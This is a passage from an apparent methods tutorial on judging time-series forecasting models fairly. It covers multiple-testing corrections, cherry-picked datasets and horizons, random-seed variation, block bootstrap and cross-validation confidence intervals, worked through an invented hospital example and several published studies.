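When tests are correlated, false wins tend to occur together, although they still average one in 20 tests. Most studies of two equal models would find none, and a few would find a column of significant results. A table in which the new model wins 15 of 20 comparisons is therefore much weaker evidence than 15 independent wins, and one lucky test period could produce it.

The best remedy is to name one primary comparison before anyone sees the test errors. The invented hospital's analysts could write down that they will compare the network with SARIMA on MAE, averaged over one to seven days ahead and over the whole test period. They can still report the RMSE or the three-day-ahead error as descriptive results. There is also a technical reason to choose the primary measure carefully. According to Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, the MASE satisfies the assumptions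 of the Diebold–Mariano test, the standard test for comparing two forecasts, but several other criteria do not.

When a study needs several tests, Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false win at 5% or less, however the tests are correlated. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if neither model were better. The analyst sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

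Suppose the tests at four horizons give p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.200. The corresponding limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first two results pass and the third fails, so the last two are treated as inconclusive. Without a correction, the first three would have counted as significant at 0.05. The simpler Bonferroni correction, which compares every p-value with 0.05/*m* (here 0.0125), would have kept only the first.

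Correcting for multiple tests makes differences hard to detect when data are few. With all 20 tests, the smallest p-value would have to be 0.0025 or less, which a 12-week test period will seldom produce for a difference of 0.3 patients. *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) compares 47 models on seven datasets, first with a Friedman test, which checks whether the models' average ranks differ more than chance would explain, and then with Holm-corrected tests on each pair. This is the recommended procedure, but if each test used only the seven dataset averages, as the paper's description suggests, no pair could pass. A model that beat another on all seven datasets would have a p-value of 0.016, and the limit for the first of the 1,081 pairs is 0.00005. A p-value of 0.016 would be low enough for a single comparison named beforehand.

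### How the choice of datasets and horizons picks the winner

Significance tests can't correct for results that a paper leaves out. In Roque and colleagues' *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, 46% of the compared models could be presented as the best by choosing which four datasets to report, without changing any error values.

Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* by retraining the models themselves. They tuned eight models on 14 datasets, training about 5,000 networks, and found that slight changes to the setup or the error measure overturned the common belief that each new model improves on the last. The detailed figures below come from their 2025 preprint, *Position*, which covered five models and more than 3,500 networks.

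In the original papers, PatchTST had the lowest mean squared error in 87.5% of its comparisons, TimeXer in 85.7%, and TimeMixer in 93.8% under one of its two test setups. When Brigato and colleagues tuned all five models in the same way, the average ranks on this measure ranged from 2.93 to 3.21, close to the average of 3 expected if the models were equally good.

iTransformer's lead in average error came mostly from one dataset. Its mean squared error averaged over the datasets was 0.57, and the next best model, TimeXer, had 0.71. On MotorImagery, a set of brain recordings, iTransformer's error was 1.69 and TimeXer's was 3.65. Without MotorImagery, iTransformer was still first, but its average error was 0.48 and the next best model's was 0.49. A single dataset can also make a model look much worse. TimeMixer's training did not converge on one dataset of exchange rates, which raised its average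 error over all 14 datasets to more than 2,400.

Dropping a forecast horizon changed which model ranked first. Brigato and colleagues took six of the datasets and four horizons, from 96 to 720 time steps, and left out one horizon at a time. The table gives the mean squared error averaged over the remaining three horizons.

| Horizon left out | DLinear | PatchTST | TimeXer | iTransformer | Lowest |
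|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.486 | 0.438 | 0.435 | 0.437 | TimeXer |
| 192 | 0.462 | 0.420 | 0.417 | 0.418 | TimeXer |
| 336 | 0.335 | 0.357 | 0.360 | 0.371 | DLinear |
| 720 | 0.406 | 0.322 | 0.323 | 0.318 | iTransformer |

The margins among the three more complex networks are so small that their order means little. DLinear, a simple linear model, came last in three rows and first in the other because it did unusually badly at the 336-step horizon. A paper that tested only the other three horizons could have reported, with a full table of accurate numbers, that a linear model beats all three networks.

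Averaging can also change the count of wins. In its original paper, iTransformer had the lowest mean squared error in 33.3% of comparisons when each dataset and horizon counted separately. Its share of wins rose to 71.4% when its developers averaged over the horizons and merged four similar electricity-transformer datasets, on which it did less well, into one. The percentages match 12 wins out of 36 and five out of seven. Merging similar datasets is defensible, since four near-copies shouldn't count four times, so a reader would be unlikely to question it. But the higher figure wouldn't mean much unless the developers had fixed the rule before seeing the results. A hospital team could raise its model's share of wins in the same way, by merging several similar wards on which the model did badly.

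To show what a sound claim would look like, Brigato and colleagues built their own model, iPatch, from parts of iTransformer and PatchTST. It had the best average rank of the six models and the second-best average errors, which many papers would have reported as a success. But a Friedman test gave a p-value of 0.95, so the differences in rank were consistent with chance. When they compared the models in pairs, the one significant result they reported was that iPatch beat iTransformer on 11 of 14 datasets (p = 0.05).

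That result is weaker than they suggest. Two equally good models would split 14 datasets at least as unevenly as 11 to 3 about 5.7% of the time, and because six models make 15 pairs, Holm's correction would require a p-value of 0.0033 or less. But they built iPatch as an upgrade of iTransformer, so this was the natural pair to test. If they had named it as the primary comparison beforehand, it would have needed no correction, and the result would be borderline.

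## What repeated training runs show

The invented hospital's analysts calculated their 95% confidence interval of 10.6 to 11.0 from ten training runs that differed only in the random seed. The arithmetic is right, but the interval accounts for much less uncertainty than a reader of the abstract would probably assume.

### What the seed changes

The seed fixes a neural network's starting weights, the order of its training batches and its dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step so that the network does not come to depend on a few of them. In boosting programs such as XGBoost, the seed can determine which days and which input variables each tree uses. Seed numbers have no meaning of their own, and a seed that works well for one network may work badly for the next.

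Run-to-run variation can be larger when data are scarce. A small LSTM with 32 units and one input has more than 4,000 weights, while three years of daily counts contain only 1,095 values. Many different sets of weights fit so few values about equally well, and the set a run ends with depends partly on its random start. With early stopping, a short validation period adds to the variation because the validation error is noisy, so training stops at a different point in each run.

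In *OrangeTree*, Tang, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained their forecasting model with five seeds on three public datasets. The standard deviation of the mean squared error was 0.008 on ETTh1, a set of hourly electricity-transformer readings that they describe as relatively small, and 0.001 on each of the two larger sets. One of the larger sets covers the same two years as ETTh1 at 15-minute intervals, so it has four times as many rows but no more seasons. Three datasets are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the explanation.

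The main results come from a single fixed seed, which gave an error of 0.428 on ETTh1. The average over five seeds was 0.432. The best competing model scored 0.438, so using the average reduces the lead from 2.3% to 1.4%. A 95% interval from the five runs (about 0.422 to 0.442) includes the competitor's score.

### Three numbers that "±" can mean

For *n* runs with errors x₁ to xₙ and average x̄, the standard deviation measures how much single runs differ from one another:

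s = √( ( (x₁ − x̄)² + … + (xₙ − x̄)² ) / (n − 1) )

The standard error measures how precisely the runs pin down their average:

standard error = s / √n

The 95% confidence interval for the average is

x̄ ± t × s / √n

where *t* depends on the number of runs. It is 4.30 for three runs, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten, and approaches 1.96 as the number grows. In the invented example *s* is 0.3, the standard error is 0.3/√10 = 0.09, and the interval extends 2.26 × 0.09 = 0.21 to either side of 10.8.

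The analysts could therefore write 10.8 ± 0.3, 10.8 ± 0.09 or 10.8 ± 0.21 about the same ten runs, and each would be correct. Suppose another team reports 11.0 ± 0.1 from ten runs without saying what ± means. If 0.1 is a standard deviation, their model's results vary a third as much as the network's. If it is a standard error, the standard deviation is 0.32 and the two models' results vary about as much as each other. The sign can also describe variation unrelated to seeds, as in the Pennsylvania study, where it showed differences between counties.

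An interval is also hard to interpret without the number of runs. In *Are Data Embeddings effective in time series forecasting?*, Nematirad, Pahwa and Natarajan (2025) removed the embedding layer from 15 forecasting models and found that accuracy usually improved. This layer turns raw inputs into longer lists of numbers. They added 95% intervals for four of the models to reflect random initialization, but did not give the number of runs. Times2D, for example, had a mean squared error of 0.466 at the 336-hour horizon, with an interval of 0.463 to 0.469. That interval could come from three runs with a standard deviation of 0.0012 or ten runs with a standard deviation of 0.0042.

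Some of the intervals are also wrong or don't support the text. For a model called PDF, the average error on the 15-minute data is 0.392, but the printed interval runs from 0.394 to 0.455, which excludes that average. The results for the separate horizons imply an interval of about 0.391 to 0.394, so the printed one is probably a misprint. Nematirad and colleagues also state that the intervals with and without the embedding layer do not overlap, but PDF's intervals on the hourly data do overlap, at 0.451 to 0.468 with the layer and 0.445 to 0.459 without it.

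### What the interval of 10.6 to 11.0 covers

The interval estimates the average MAE the analysts would get if they retrained the same network a very large number of times, with the same settings and training data, and scored every copy on the same 84 days. SARIMA's MAE on those days was 11.1, which is outside the interval, so the analysts have reasonable evidence that networks trained their way have a lower average MAE than SARIMA over those 12 weeks.

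The analysts could make the evidence look much stronger by training the network more times overnight. With 100 runs and the same standard deviation, the interval would narrow to between 10.74 and 10.86, but the network would not have been tested on a single extra day. If the 12 test weeks happened to be easy to forecast, all 100 copies would score too well, and the extra runs would only make the average of those scores more precise. An interval calculated over test weeks is normally much wider.

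The same applies to the intervals in the embeddings study. They are narrow, often less than 1% to either side of the average, and Nematirad and colleagues describe the improvements as statistically significant. But the hourly test period is 2,881 hours, or about four months. The runs are evidence that retraining would usually give the same result in those four months, but they don't show whether the result would hold in the next four.

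The interval is also too narrow for a hospital that will install one trained copy. Single runs vary more than their average does, so a 95% range for the MAE of one new copy on the same 84 days is

10.8 ± 2.26 × 0.3 × √(1 + 1/10), or about 10.1 to 11.5

This range includes SARIMA's 11.1. If the runs follow a normal distribution, about one in six retrained copies would do worse than SARIMA on these days, even though the copies do better on average.

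SARIMA has no run-to-run variation, but reporting its spread across seeds as zero can suggest that the researchers knew its long-run error exactly. In *HopFormer*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026) correctly mark the spread of a method run only once as undefined instead of zero.

### The best of ten runs

Researchers sometimes report only the run with the lowest test error. The effect is easy to calculate if the runs follow a normal distribution. The lowest of ten values is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so in the invented example it would be about

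10.8 − 1.54 × 0.3 = 10.3

The improvement over SARIMA would rise from 2.7% to 6.9% without any change to the network. The table shows how the number of runs affects the interval and the lowest error.

| Training runs | 95% interval for the average extends, to either side | Expected lowest MAE | Apparent improvement over SARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 10.5 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.37 | 10.5 | 5.8% |
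| 10 | 0.21 | 10.3 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 0.06 | 10.0 | 9.5% |

Reporting only the best run becomes more misleading as the number of runs grows, even though the average becomes more precise. It also favours models whose results vary more between runs. If a second network had the same average of 10.8 but a standard deviation of 0.6, its best run out of ten would score about 9.9.

Part of the best run's advantage may be real, since some copies end up with better weights than others. But part of it comes from weights that happened to suit those 84 days. If half the variance between the runs reflected lasting differences, we would expect the copy that scored 10.3 to score about 10.6 on a similar set of new days. If none of it did, we would expect a score of 10.8.

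A hospital can fairly pick the best of several training runs if its analysts choose the random seed on the validation period, as they would any other setting, and report that run's test error, however high it is.

A reader usually can't tell whether a single reported result came from the first run or the best of many. If a paper gives one MAE for a neural network and does not mention seeds, a large part of a small gain may have come from reporting the best run.

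### What an unstable model looks like

Repeated runs are most valuable when their results differ. Gondal, Qudous and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable PM2.5 Forecasting for Urban Air Quality*, forecast hourly fine-particle concentrations in Beijing a week ahead, from 23 weekly origins. They compared SARIMAX, Prophet and NeuralProphet, a neural-network extension of Prophet. In one part of the study, they trained each model on about four years of data and kept it unchanged through the test. The MAE was 30.5 micrograms per cubic metre for SARIMAX and 43.9 for Prophet. For NeuralProphet, it was 53.4, 52.4 and 34.9 with three different seeds.

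With either of the first two seeds, NeuralProphet came last. With the third, it beat Prophet by 21%. The three runs average 46.9 with a standard deviation of 10.4, and the 95% interval for the average is

46.9 ± 4.30 × 10.4/√3, or about 21 to 73

That interval includes the errors of both other models, so three runs cannot establish where NeuralProphet ranks. The interval is also only a rough guide, because its formula assumes normally distributed results. Two results near 53 and one near 35 could mean that training settles into one of two quite different solutions, and finding out how often each occurs would take many more runs. The results varied this much even though the four years of data contain more than 35,000 hourly values, so a long record does not guarantee stable training.

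Gondal and colleagues tested a simple correction that adds a running average of the model's errors in past weeks to its next forecasts, and the runs also changed the study's conclusion about it. The table gives the MAE for each seed.

| Seed | Trained once | With the correction | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 53.4 | 37.6 | 30% lower |
| 123 | 52.4 | 38.0 | 27% lower |
| 2026 | 34.9 | 35.5 | 2% higher |

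With only seed 42, the seed used for the main comparison, the correction would have looked like a reliable 30% improvement, while with only seed 2026 it would have looked useless. The standard deviation across the three seeds fell from 10.4 to 1.4 after the correction, which suggests that the runs differed mainly in how far their forecasts were too high or too low overall. A hospital team that finds a similar spread could try the same simple correction before giving up on the network.

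Gondal and colleagues also keep the variation between seeds separate from the variation between weeks, and label each. They give SARIMAX's average weekly error as 30.66 ± 14.99 across 23 weeks and NeuralProphet's average error as 46.88 ± 10.40 across three seeds.

### Seeds and test windows vary separately

The HopFormer study separates the same two sources of variation for a large set of models. HopFormer forecasts from outside variables such as prices and promotions, then uses a pretrained network to forecast what those variables leave unexplained. Zhang and colleagues trained it and its competitors with three seeds and scored them from successive forecast origins. They report one standard deviation across the test windows, after averaging the seeds, and another across the seeds, after averaging the windows. The table shows four of their results, measured by MASE.

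| Model and data | Average error | Standard deviation across windows | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopFormer, electricity prices | 0.524 | 0.411 | 0.001 |
| HopFormer, simulated sales | 0.313 | 0.033 | 0.049 |
| NBEATSx, store sales | 1.137 | 0.344 | 0.708 |
| TiDE, simulated electricity use | 3.025 | 1.272 | 3.261 |

On electricity prices, the three copies of HopFormer performed almost identically, but the difficulty of the forecast varied enormously from day to day. A confidence interval based only on the seeds would have been extremely narrow and almost useless for predicting the model's future error. On simulated electricity use, by contrast, TiDE's standard deviation across seeds is larger than its average error, as it would be if two runs had errors near 1.1 and one had an error near 6.8. One failed run probably accounts for most of TiDE's poor average, and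 a single run could have made TiDE look either acceptable or very poor.

Neither column can replace the other, and a paper that reports only one may omit the larger. Zhang and colleagues also note that the spread across windows is not a standard error, and that the spread across training seeds does not measure uncertainty about new datasets.

Their repeated runs leave out the variation that comes from searching for the best settings. They ran the search with one seed and reused its settings for the other two, which is common because the search takes the most computation. The spread across seeds therefore shows how much the result changes from retraining a network with fixed settings. It would probably be larger if each run included its own search. Bouthillier and colleagues found in 2021 that the search moved results about as much as the starting weights did, and they recommended changing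 as many sources of variation as possible between runs.

### When the winner changes with the seed

Changing the seed can also change which method ranks first. In *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting*, Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque (2026) compared seven ways of splitting data when choosing among ten kinds of neural network, and ran the whole comparison on 11 datasets with each of three seeds. "Holdout", a single random split of the series, had the best average rank with two of the seeds. "K-Holdout", which repeats that split five times and averages the results, ranked first with the third seed but fifth and sixth with the other two.

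One of the datasets contains 767 monthly hospital series, each about seven years long. For each of four methods, the table gives the resulting network's MASE on these series.

| Method for choosing the network | Seed 123 | Seed 456 | Seed 789 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.806 | 0.840 | 0.787 | 0.811 |
| Five-fold split | 0.800 | 0.795 | 0.796 | 0.797 |
| Monte Carlo split | 0.796 | 0.797 | 0.796 | 0.796 |
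| Splitting by time only | 0.808 | 0.803 | 0.802 | 0.804 |

A different method had the lowest error with each seed. The bootstrap, which draws the training series at random with repeats, was the worst of the seven methods with seed 456 and the best with seed 789. Its error varied by 0.053 between seeds, while the seven methods' average errors differ by only 0.018. The procedure also chooses series and settings at random, so changing the seed may have changed more than the starting weights.

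Splitting by time only, the usual method in forecasting, had the worst or second-worst average rank with every seed. Cerqueira and colleagues had withheld 30% of the series from training to imitate new series appearing later. When every series was available for training, splitting by time only had the best average rank, so their finding may not apply to a hospital that forecasts the same wards every year.

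### The case for repeated runs

A claim about a training method needs repeated runs, even though they add no test days, because anyone who copies the method will get a different random start. The average over several runs estimates the result they should expect, and the standard deviation shows how much their own result could differ from that average.

Stability also matters to a hospital that retrains its network every month. If the MAE varies by 0.3 between copies trained on identical data, the forecasts will get worse in some months for no reason that staff can see. A model with a slightly higher average error but no such variation may be easier to manage.

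### How many runs, and whether to average their forecasts

Three runs are enough to reveal severe instability but too few to measure its size. If three runs have a standard deviation of 0.3, the true value could lie anywhere between about 0.16 and 1.9. With ten runs, the range is 0.2 to 0.55. The Shaanxi study used five seeds, and Antczak and colleagues used ten. Ten is a sensible default for a hospital's daily counts, where training usually takes minutes. An interval with a half-width of *w* requires roughly (2s/w)² runs, so the invented network would need about 36 runs for a half-width of 0.1. Beyond 20 runs or so, a longer test period is nearly always a better use of effort.

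Analysts who have trained ten copies can also average the ten forecasts for each day and score the combined forecast, which is different from averaging the ten scores. Suppose 150 patients arrive, one copy forecasts 140 and another forecasts 164. The errors are 10 and 14, so the average error is 12. The average forecast is 152, with an error of 2. If both copies had been too low, at 140 and 144, the average error and the error of the average forecast would both be 8. The MAE of the averaged forecast can never be higher than the average MAE of the single runs, and it is lower whenever some copies are too high on a day when others are too low.

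The gain from averaging depends on how much the copies' forecasts for the same day differ. If the invented network's ten forecasts for a given day typically had a standard deviation of four patients, averaging them would lower the MAE from 10.8 to about 10.4, assuming normally distributed errors. That is nearly as low as the MAE of the best of the ten runs, without using the test period to choose a run. The hospital would have to run all ten copies every week to get that accuracy.

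A paper should state which of the two figures it reports, since 10.8 is for a single network and 10.4 is for the combined forecast of ten. Gondal and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both state clearly that they average scores, not forecasts. If the analysts report the combined forecast, they should also use a combined forecast as the baseline. Averaging SARIMA with exponential smoothing takes very little extra computing and would often lower the baseline's error too.

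## Computing a confidence interval from the test period

The invented hospital's analysts got their interval of 10.6 to 11.0 by repeating the training, so it does not account for the choice of test weeks. To estimate how much the network's MAE might differ in other weeks, they have to look at how much it varied from week to week during the test.

### An interval over twelve weeks

For each test week, the analysts average the network's absolute errors over the seven days and the ten training runs. The 12 weekly MAEs are

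9.4, 12.1, 8.7, 14.3, 10.2, 9.9, 13.0, 8.8, 11.6, 9.5, 12.9, 9.2

Their average is 10.8 and their standard deviation is 1.90, so the standard error is 1.90/√12 = 0.55. With 12 values the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.20, which gives

10.8 ± 2.20 × 0.55, or 9.6 to 12.0

This interval is more than five times as wide as the one across seeds, and SARIMA's MAE of 11.1 is well inside it. The two models could still differ in accuracy. A week that is hard for the network is probably hard for SARIMA too, so a comparison has to use the week-by-week differences between their errors, which the next section covers.

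The calculation assumes that the weeks are independent. If the model underestimates an influenza wave for a month, this assumption fails because the errors in neighbouring weeks are all large. If the weekly errors had a correlation of 0.3 from one week to the next, shrinking by the same factor with each further week, the interval would widen to between 9.2 and 12.4. Twelve weeks are too few to check for such a correlation, because an estimate from them has a standard error of about 0.29. The analysts could not tell a true value of 0.3 from zero.

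The formula also works less well when the errors in a few weeks are far larger than in the rest, as often happens in hospital data. Hesterberg (2014) explains in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* that a sample with too few of the extreme values has too low an average and too low a standard deviation, which makes the interval too low and too narrow. A test period without a surge would have this effect on the interval for a forecasting model's average error.

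The errors in the invented weeks probably vary less from week to week than real ones would. If daily forecast errors follow a normal distribution and the MAE is 10.8, the daily absolute errors have a standard deviation of about 8.2. Averages of seven independent days would then have a standard deviation of 3.1 rather than 1.90, even if every week were equally hard to forecast. With 3.1, the interval would run from 8.8 to 12.8.

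### The block bootstrap, step by step

The bootstrap imitates repeating a study by drawing new samples from the data already collected. Drawing single days at random would destroy the correlation between neighbouring days, so for time series analysts draw blocks of consecutive days.

1. They choose a block length. One week is a natural start, because the seven forecasts made on a Sunday night share the same missing information and each block then contains every weekday once.
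2. They draw 12 weeks at random from the 12 test weeks, putting each week back after drawing it. One draw might contain weeks 4 and 7 twice and leave out weeks 8 and 10.
3. They recompute the error measure on the drawn weeks. For that draw the MAE is 11.55.
4. They repeat the drawing and recomputing many times. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 for routine use, so that two people with the same data get nearly the same answer.
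5. They sort the 10,000 results and take the values at the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval.

For the invented weeks, the interval is about 9.8 to 11.9. The analysts don't need to retrain the models, because they resample errors they already recorded, and the calculation takes seconds.

*Improving Coverage Accuracy of Block Bootstrap Confidence Intervals* (2008) describes the more general version, in which the blocks can overlap. With two-week blocks, the candidates are weeks 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and so on to 11–12. The analysts draw six and join them end to end. According to *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018), overlapping blocks are somewhat more accurate than separate ones, but the numerical difference is often very small. When forecasts start on Sundays, blocks should start on Mondays, or they will split sets of forecasts that belong together.

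### Choosing the block length

Blocks must be long enough to contain most of the correlation between errors. One-week blocks preserve the correlation within a week but remove any correlation between weeks. Longer blocks preserve more of the correlation but leave fewer blocks to draw from. According to *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics*, the best block length for estimating a variance is proportional to the cube root of the length of the series, so a record eight times as long needs blocks twice as long. This rule does not give the length itself, and results can be sensitive to the choice, so analysts should try two or three lengths.

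In the invented example, overlapping two-week blocks give an interval of 10.4 to 11.4, about half as wide as the interval from one-week blocks. It is narrower because the bad weeks in this list happen to be followed by good ones (the correlation between neighbouring weeks is −0.72), so nearly every two-week block averages a bad week with a good one. There is no obvious reason why a hospital's forecast errors should alternate like this, and 12 weeks are weak evidence that they do. The analysts should therefore keep the wider interval from one-week blocks, and use longer blocks to check whether correlation has made it too narrow, not to narrow it further.

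Zhang and colleagues set a good example in the HopFormer study from the previous section. They resampled blocks of successive forecast origins 10,000 times, letting blocks wrap around from the last origin to the first so that every origin had the same chance of selection. They fixed three block lengths and called a difference stable only if it had the same direction and stayed significant at all three after Holm's correction. This changed some conclusions. On simulated electricity use, for example, their model had a lower MAPE than the pretrained network adapted without their first stage, with a corrected p-value of 0.013 at the main block length. The difference did not hold with longer blocks, so they did not count it as stable.

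### Why few blocks give narrow intervals

The bootstrap interval of 9.8 to 11.9 is about 15% narrower than the formula's interval of 9.6 to 12.0, and the formula's is more accurate. Taking percentiles of resampled averages ignores the uncertainty in estimating how much weeks vary from only 12 of them. The formula accounts for this by using 2.20 instead of 1.96. Resampling also treats the 12 weeks as if they were all possible weeks, which slightly understates the variation. Hesterberg calculated the combined effect of these two problems for independent, normally distributed values.

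| Independent blocks | Width of the bootstrap interval relative to the formula's | How often a "95%" interval contains the true average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 85% |
| 10 | 82% | 90% |
| 20 | 91% | 93% |
| 40 | 96% | 94% |

Hesterberg points out that people tend to use the bootstrap when samples are small, which is when the simple percentile version does worst. One correction is to take more extreme percentiles, roughly the 1.1th and 98.9th for 12 blocks, which widens the interval to about the formula's width. With four-week blocks, the invented test would contain only three separate blocks. Resampling those could produce at most ten different averages, too few for any choice of percentiles to correct the interval.

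In the simulations of *Fixed-b Subsampling and Block Bootstrap* (2012), block bootstrap intervals contained the true value too rarely, and the shortfall grew as neighbouring values became more strongly correlated. In *Conformal Coverage of Time Series* (2026), both the block bootstrap and a formula that adds estimated correlations to the variance substantially underestimated uncertainty when correlations faded very slowly. *Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal* (2024) applied the block bootstrap to simulated draws from a statistical model. The default block of ten values was apparently too short, and some intervals contained the true value up to 15% less often than intended.

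Nearly all these errors make the interval too narrow, so a block bootstrap interval from a short hospital test is best read as a minimum width. The interval also reflects only the kinds of week in the test, since resampling 12 winter weeks can't produce a July week.

### Why the RMSE needs resampling

The MAE is a plain average, so the analysts can get its standard error from the weekly values. The RMSE is the square root of an average, so weekly RMSEs do not average to the overall figure. For example, if a model has an RMSE of 10 in one week and 20 in the next, the average is 15, but the RMSE over both weeks is √((100 + 400)/2) = 15.8. An interval around the average of the weekly values would be centred on 15 instead of 15.8.

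With the bootstrap, the analysts draw weeks as before, average the squared errors of all the drawn days, and take the square root once at the end. The same approach works for R² and any other measure without a simple formula.

An RMSE interval can depend heavily on a single day. Suppose the network's RMSE is 13.5 on 83 of the 84 days, and on the remaining day its forecast is off by 60 patients because of a major accident nearby. The RMSE over all 84 days is 14.9. The week of the accident will be missing from about 35% of the resamples, where the RMSE falls to about 13.5, and in some others the accident will count two or three times. The interval is wide because the data contain only one such day, which gives the analysts little basis for estimating how often such days will occur. They should report the RMSE with and without that day and explain what happened.

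### Adding the training runs

The interval of 9.6 to 12.0 leaves out run-to-run variation because it treats the average of the ten training runs as exact. To include this variation, the analysts add a second level to each resample. They draw 12 weeks, then draw ten runs with replacement from the original ten, and average the errors of those runs in those weeks. The drawn runs must stay the same for all 12 weeks, because each run is a single network whose errors differ from those of other networks in ways that persist from week to week. Drawing new runs for each week would average out those differences.

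In this example, resampling the runs as well as the weeks barely changes the standard error of the average. The weeks contribute 0.55 and the runs 0.09, for a total of √(0.55² + 0.09²) = 0.56. But a hospital that will install a single copy of the model should draw one run in each resample instead of ten. Averaging then no longer reduces the run-to-run standard deviation of 0.3, and the interval becomes about 9.4 to 12.2.

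If the analysts retrain the network every week with a new seed, each weekly error comes from a different network. The variation between weeks already includes the variation between runs, so a second level would count it twice.

Zhang and colleagues averaged results across seeds before resampling, which is simpler and loses little when runs agree closely. For a model as unstable as TiDE was on simulated electricity use, an interval from resampling time alone would leave out the largest source of uncertainty, the variation between runs. Resampling three runs would not measure that variation well either.

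### Intervals across cross-validation folds

Some papers split the data into ten folds, calculate the error on each, and divide the standard deviation of the ten errors by √10. The resulting interval is usually too narrow because the ten errors are not independent. Any two of the ten models share eight-ninths of their training data, and every observation is used for both training and testing.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, simulated 90 observations with 1,000 input variables, only four of which affected the outcome. They fitted a logistic regression with ten-fold cross-validation and calculated intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time. The intervals missed it 31% of the time and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended rate. Bengio and Grandvalet (2003), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, had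 proved that no formula can estimate the variance of the cross-validation error estimate without bias for every kind of data, so any correction is approximate.

The best-known approximation comes from Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*. If the errors from *J* splits have a correlation of ρ and a sample variance of *S*², an unbiased estimate of the variance of their average is

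(1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)) × S²

The usual formula sets ρ to zero. Nobody knows the true ρ, so Nadeau and Bengio replaced it with the share of the data used for testing. This would be exact if the error on a test case depended only on that case and on how much training data there was. The formula then becomes

(1/J + test size/training size) × S²

With ten folds, the bracket is 1/10 + 1/9 = 0.21 instead of 0.10, so the standard error is 1.45 times as large. The correction is much larger when researchers repeat the cross-validation with new random splits. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026) used 20 repeats of ten folds, which produced 200 errors, and the corrected standard error was about 4.8 times the uncorrected one. The second term in the bracket stays at 1/9 however many repeats are run, because repeats add no data.

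How well the correction works depends on the problem. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) calculated 95% intervals from five-fold cross-validation on more than 1,700 classification datasets and checked whether each contained the result on a held-out half of the data. The usual interval contained it about 59% of the time, and the corrected one about 76%. These figures understate how often the intervals contain the true performance, because the held-out result is itself an estimate from limited data. If it is about as uncertain as the cross-validation result, even a perfect 95% interval would contain it only 83% of the time. By contrast, *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) identifies a setting in which the correction makes the variance too large.

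Bates and colleagues and Nadeau and Bengio assume independent observations and don't deal with time series. In a hospital, the correlation between days would add to the correlation between folds. For the invented hospital, it is better to compute the interval over the weeks of a rolling-origin test.

The 12 training sets in the example are almost identical, since each contains between 1,011 and 1,088 days of the same record. The interval of 9.6 to 12.0 therefore describes how the network might do in other weeks after training on this particular history, but not how the same method would do after training on a different three years.

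### An interval from eight years of forecasts in Florida

Huang and colleagues had far more test data than most hospital studies. Their Florida department sees about 85 patients a day, and its record runs from March 2017 to December 2025. They compared two statistical models with three machine-learning models on, by their count, 453 weekly forecasts. The last column gives the Diebold–Mariano statistic for each comparison with XGBoost, where a negative value means XGBoost had smaller errors.

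| Model | MAE (95% confidence interval) | RMSE | Diebold–Mariano statistic against XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARIMA | 9.60 (9.29–9.91) | 12.76 | 0.07 (p = 0.94) |
| XGBoost | 9.61 (9.31–9.91) | 12.63 | – |
| LightGBM | 9.64 (9.33–9.94) | 12.68 | −0.52 (p = 0.60) |
| ARIMA | 10.54 (10.21–10.87) | 13.85 | −6.09 (p < 0.001) |
| LSTM | 12.01 (11.63–12.39) | 15.83 | −6.96 (p < 0.001) |

SARIMA did as well as the two boosting programs, and Huang and colleagues sensibly conclude that a hospital does not need machine learning to forecast accurately. Their data support this for their own department. The LSTM came last, perhaps because each version was trained on only a year of data.

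A reader can check how they calculated the intervals, because the RMSE and the MAE together determine how much the daily absolute errors vary:

variance of the absolute errors = RMSE² − MAE²

For SARIMA, the variance of the absolute errors is 12.76² − 9.60² = 70.7, so their standard deviation is 8.4 patients. If the errors on all 3,171 days of the 453 weeks were independent, the interval would extend 1.96 × 8.4/√3,171 = 0.29 patients to either side of the mean absolute error, compared with the 0.31 the paper reports.

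The small gap probably comes from the count of 453 weekly forecasts, which can't be right for the design the paper describes. After 365 days of training, a record of 3,202 days has room for only 405 weekly forecasts, or 2,835 days. Assuming 2,835 independent days reproduces the reported interval width for all five models, from 0.30 for XGBoost to 0.38 for the LSTM, so the intervals almost certainly treat every day as independent.

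Correlation between the errors on different days would widen these intervals. If the absolute errors had a correlation of 0.2 from one day to the next, and the correlation shrank by the same factor with each further day, SARIMA's interval would extend 0.38 to either side. With a correlation of 0.4, it would extend 0.47. The paper reports no correlations, but it notes that errors grew during periods of extreme fluctuation, which means that days with large errors came in clusters.

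The LSTM's MAE was 2.40 higher than XGBoost's, with a Diebold–Mariano statistic of 6.96. The test allows for correlation between nearby days, and if it compared absolute errors, the statistic implies a standard error of about 0.34 for the difference. If the days were independent, the standard error could not be much above 0.25, unless one model tended to do well on the days when the other did badly. This also suggests that the errors were probably correlated enough to matter, at least for the LSTM.

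Slow changes would matter even more. The forecasts cover less than eight years, including a pandemic. If the department's true average error differed from year to year with a standard deviation of one patient, the interval would extend at least 0.77 to either side, making it about two and a half times as wide as reported. Most of that width would come from having so few years, so adding 1,000 more days from the same years would not help.

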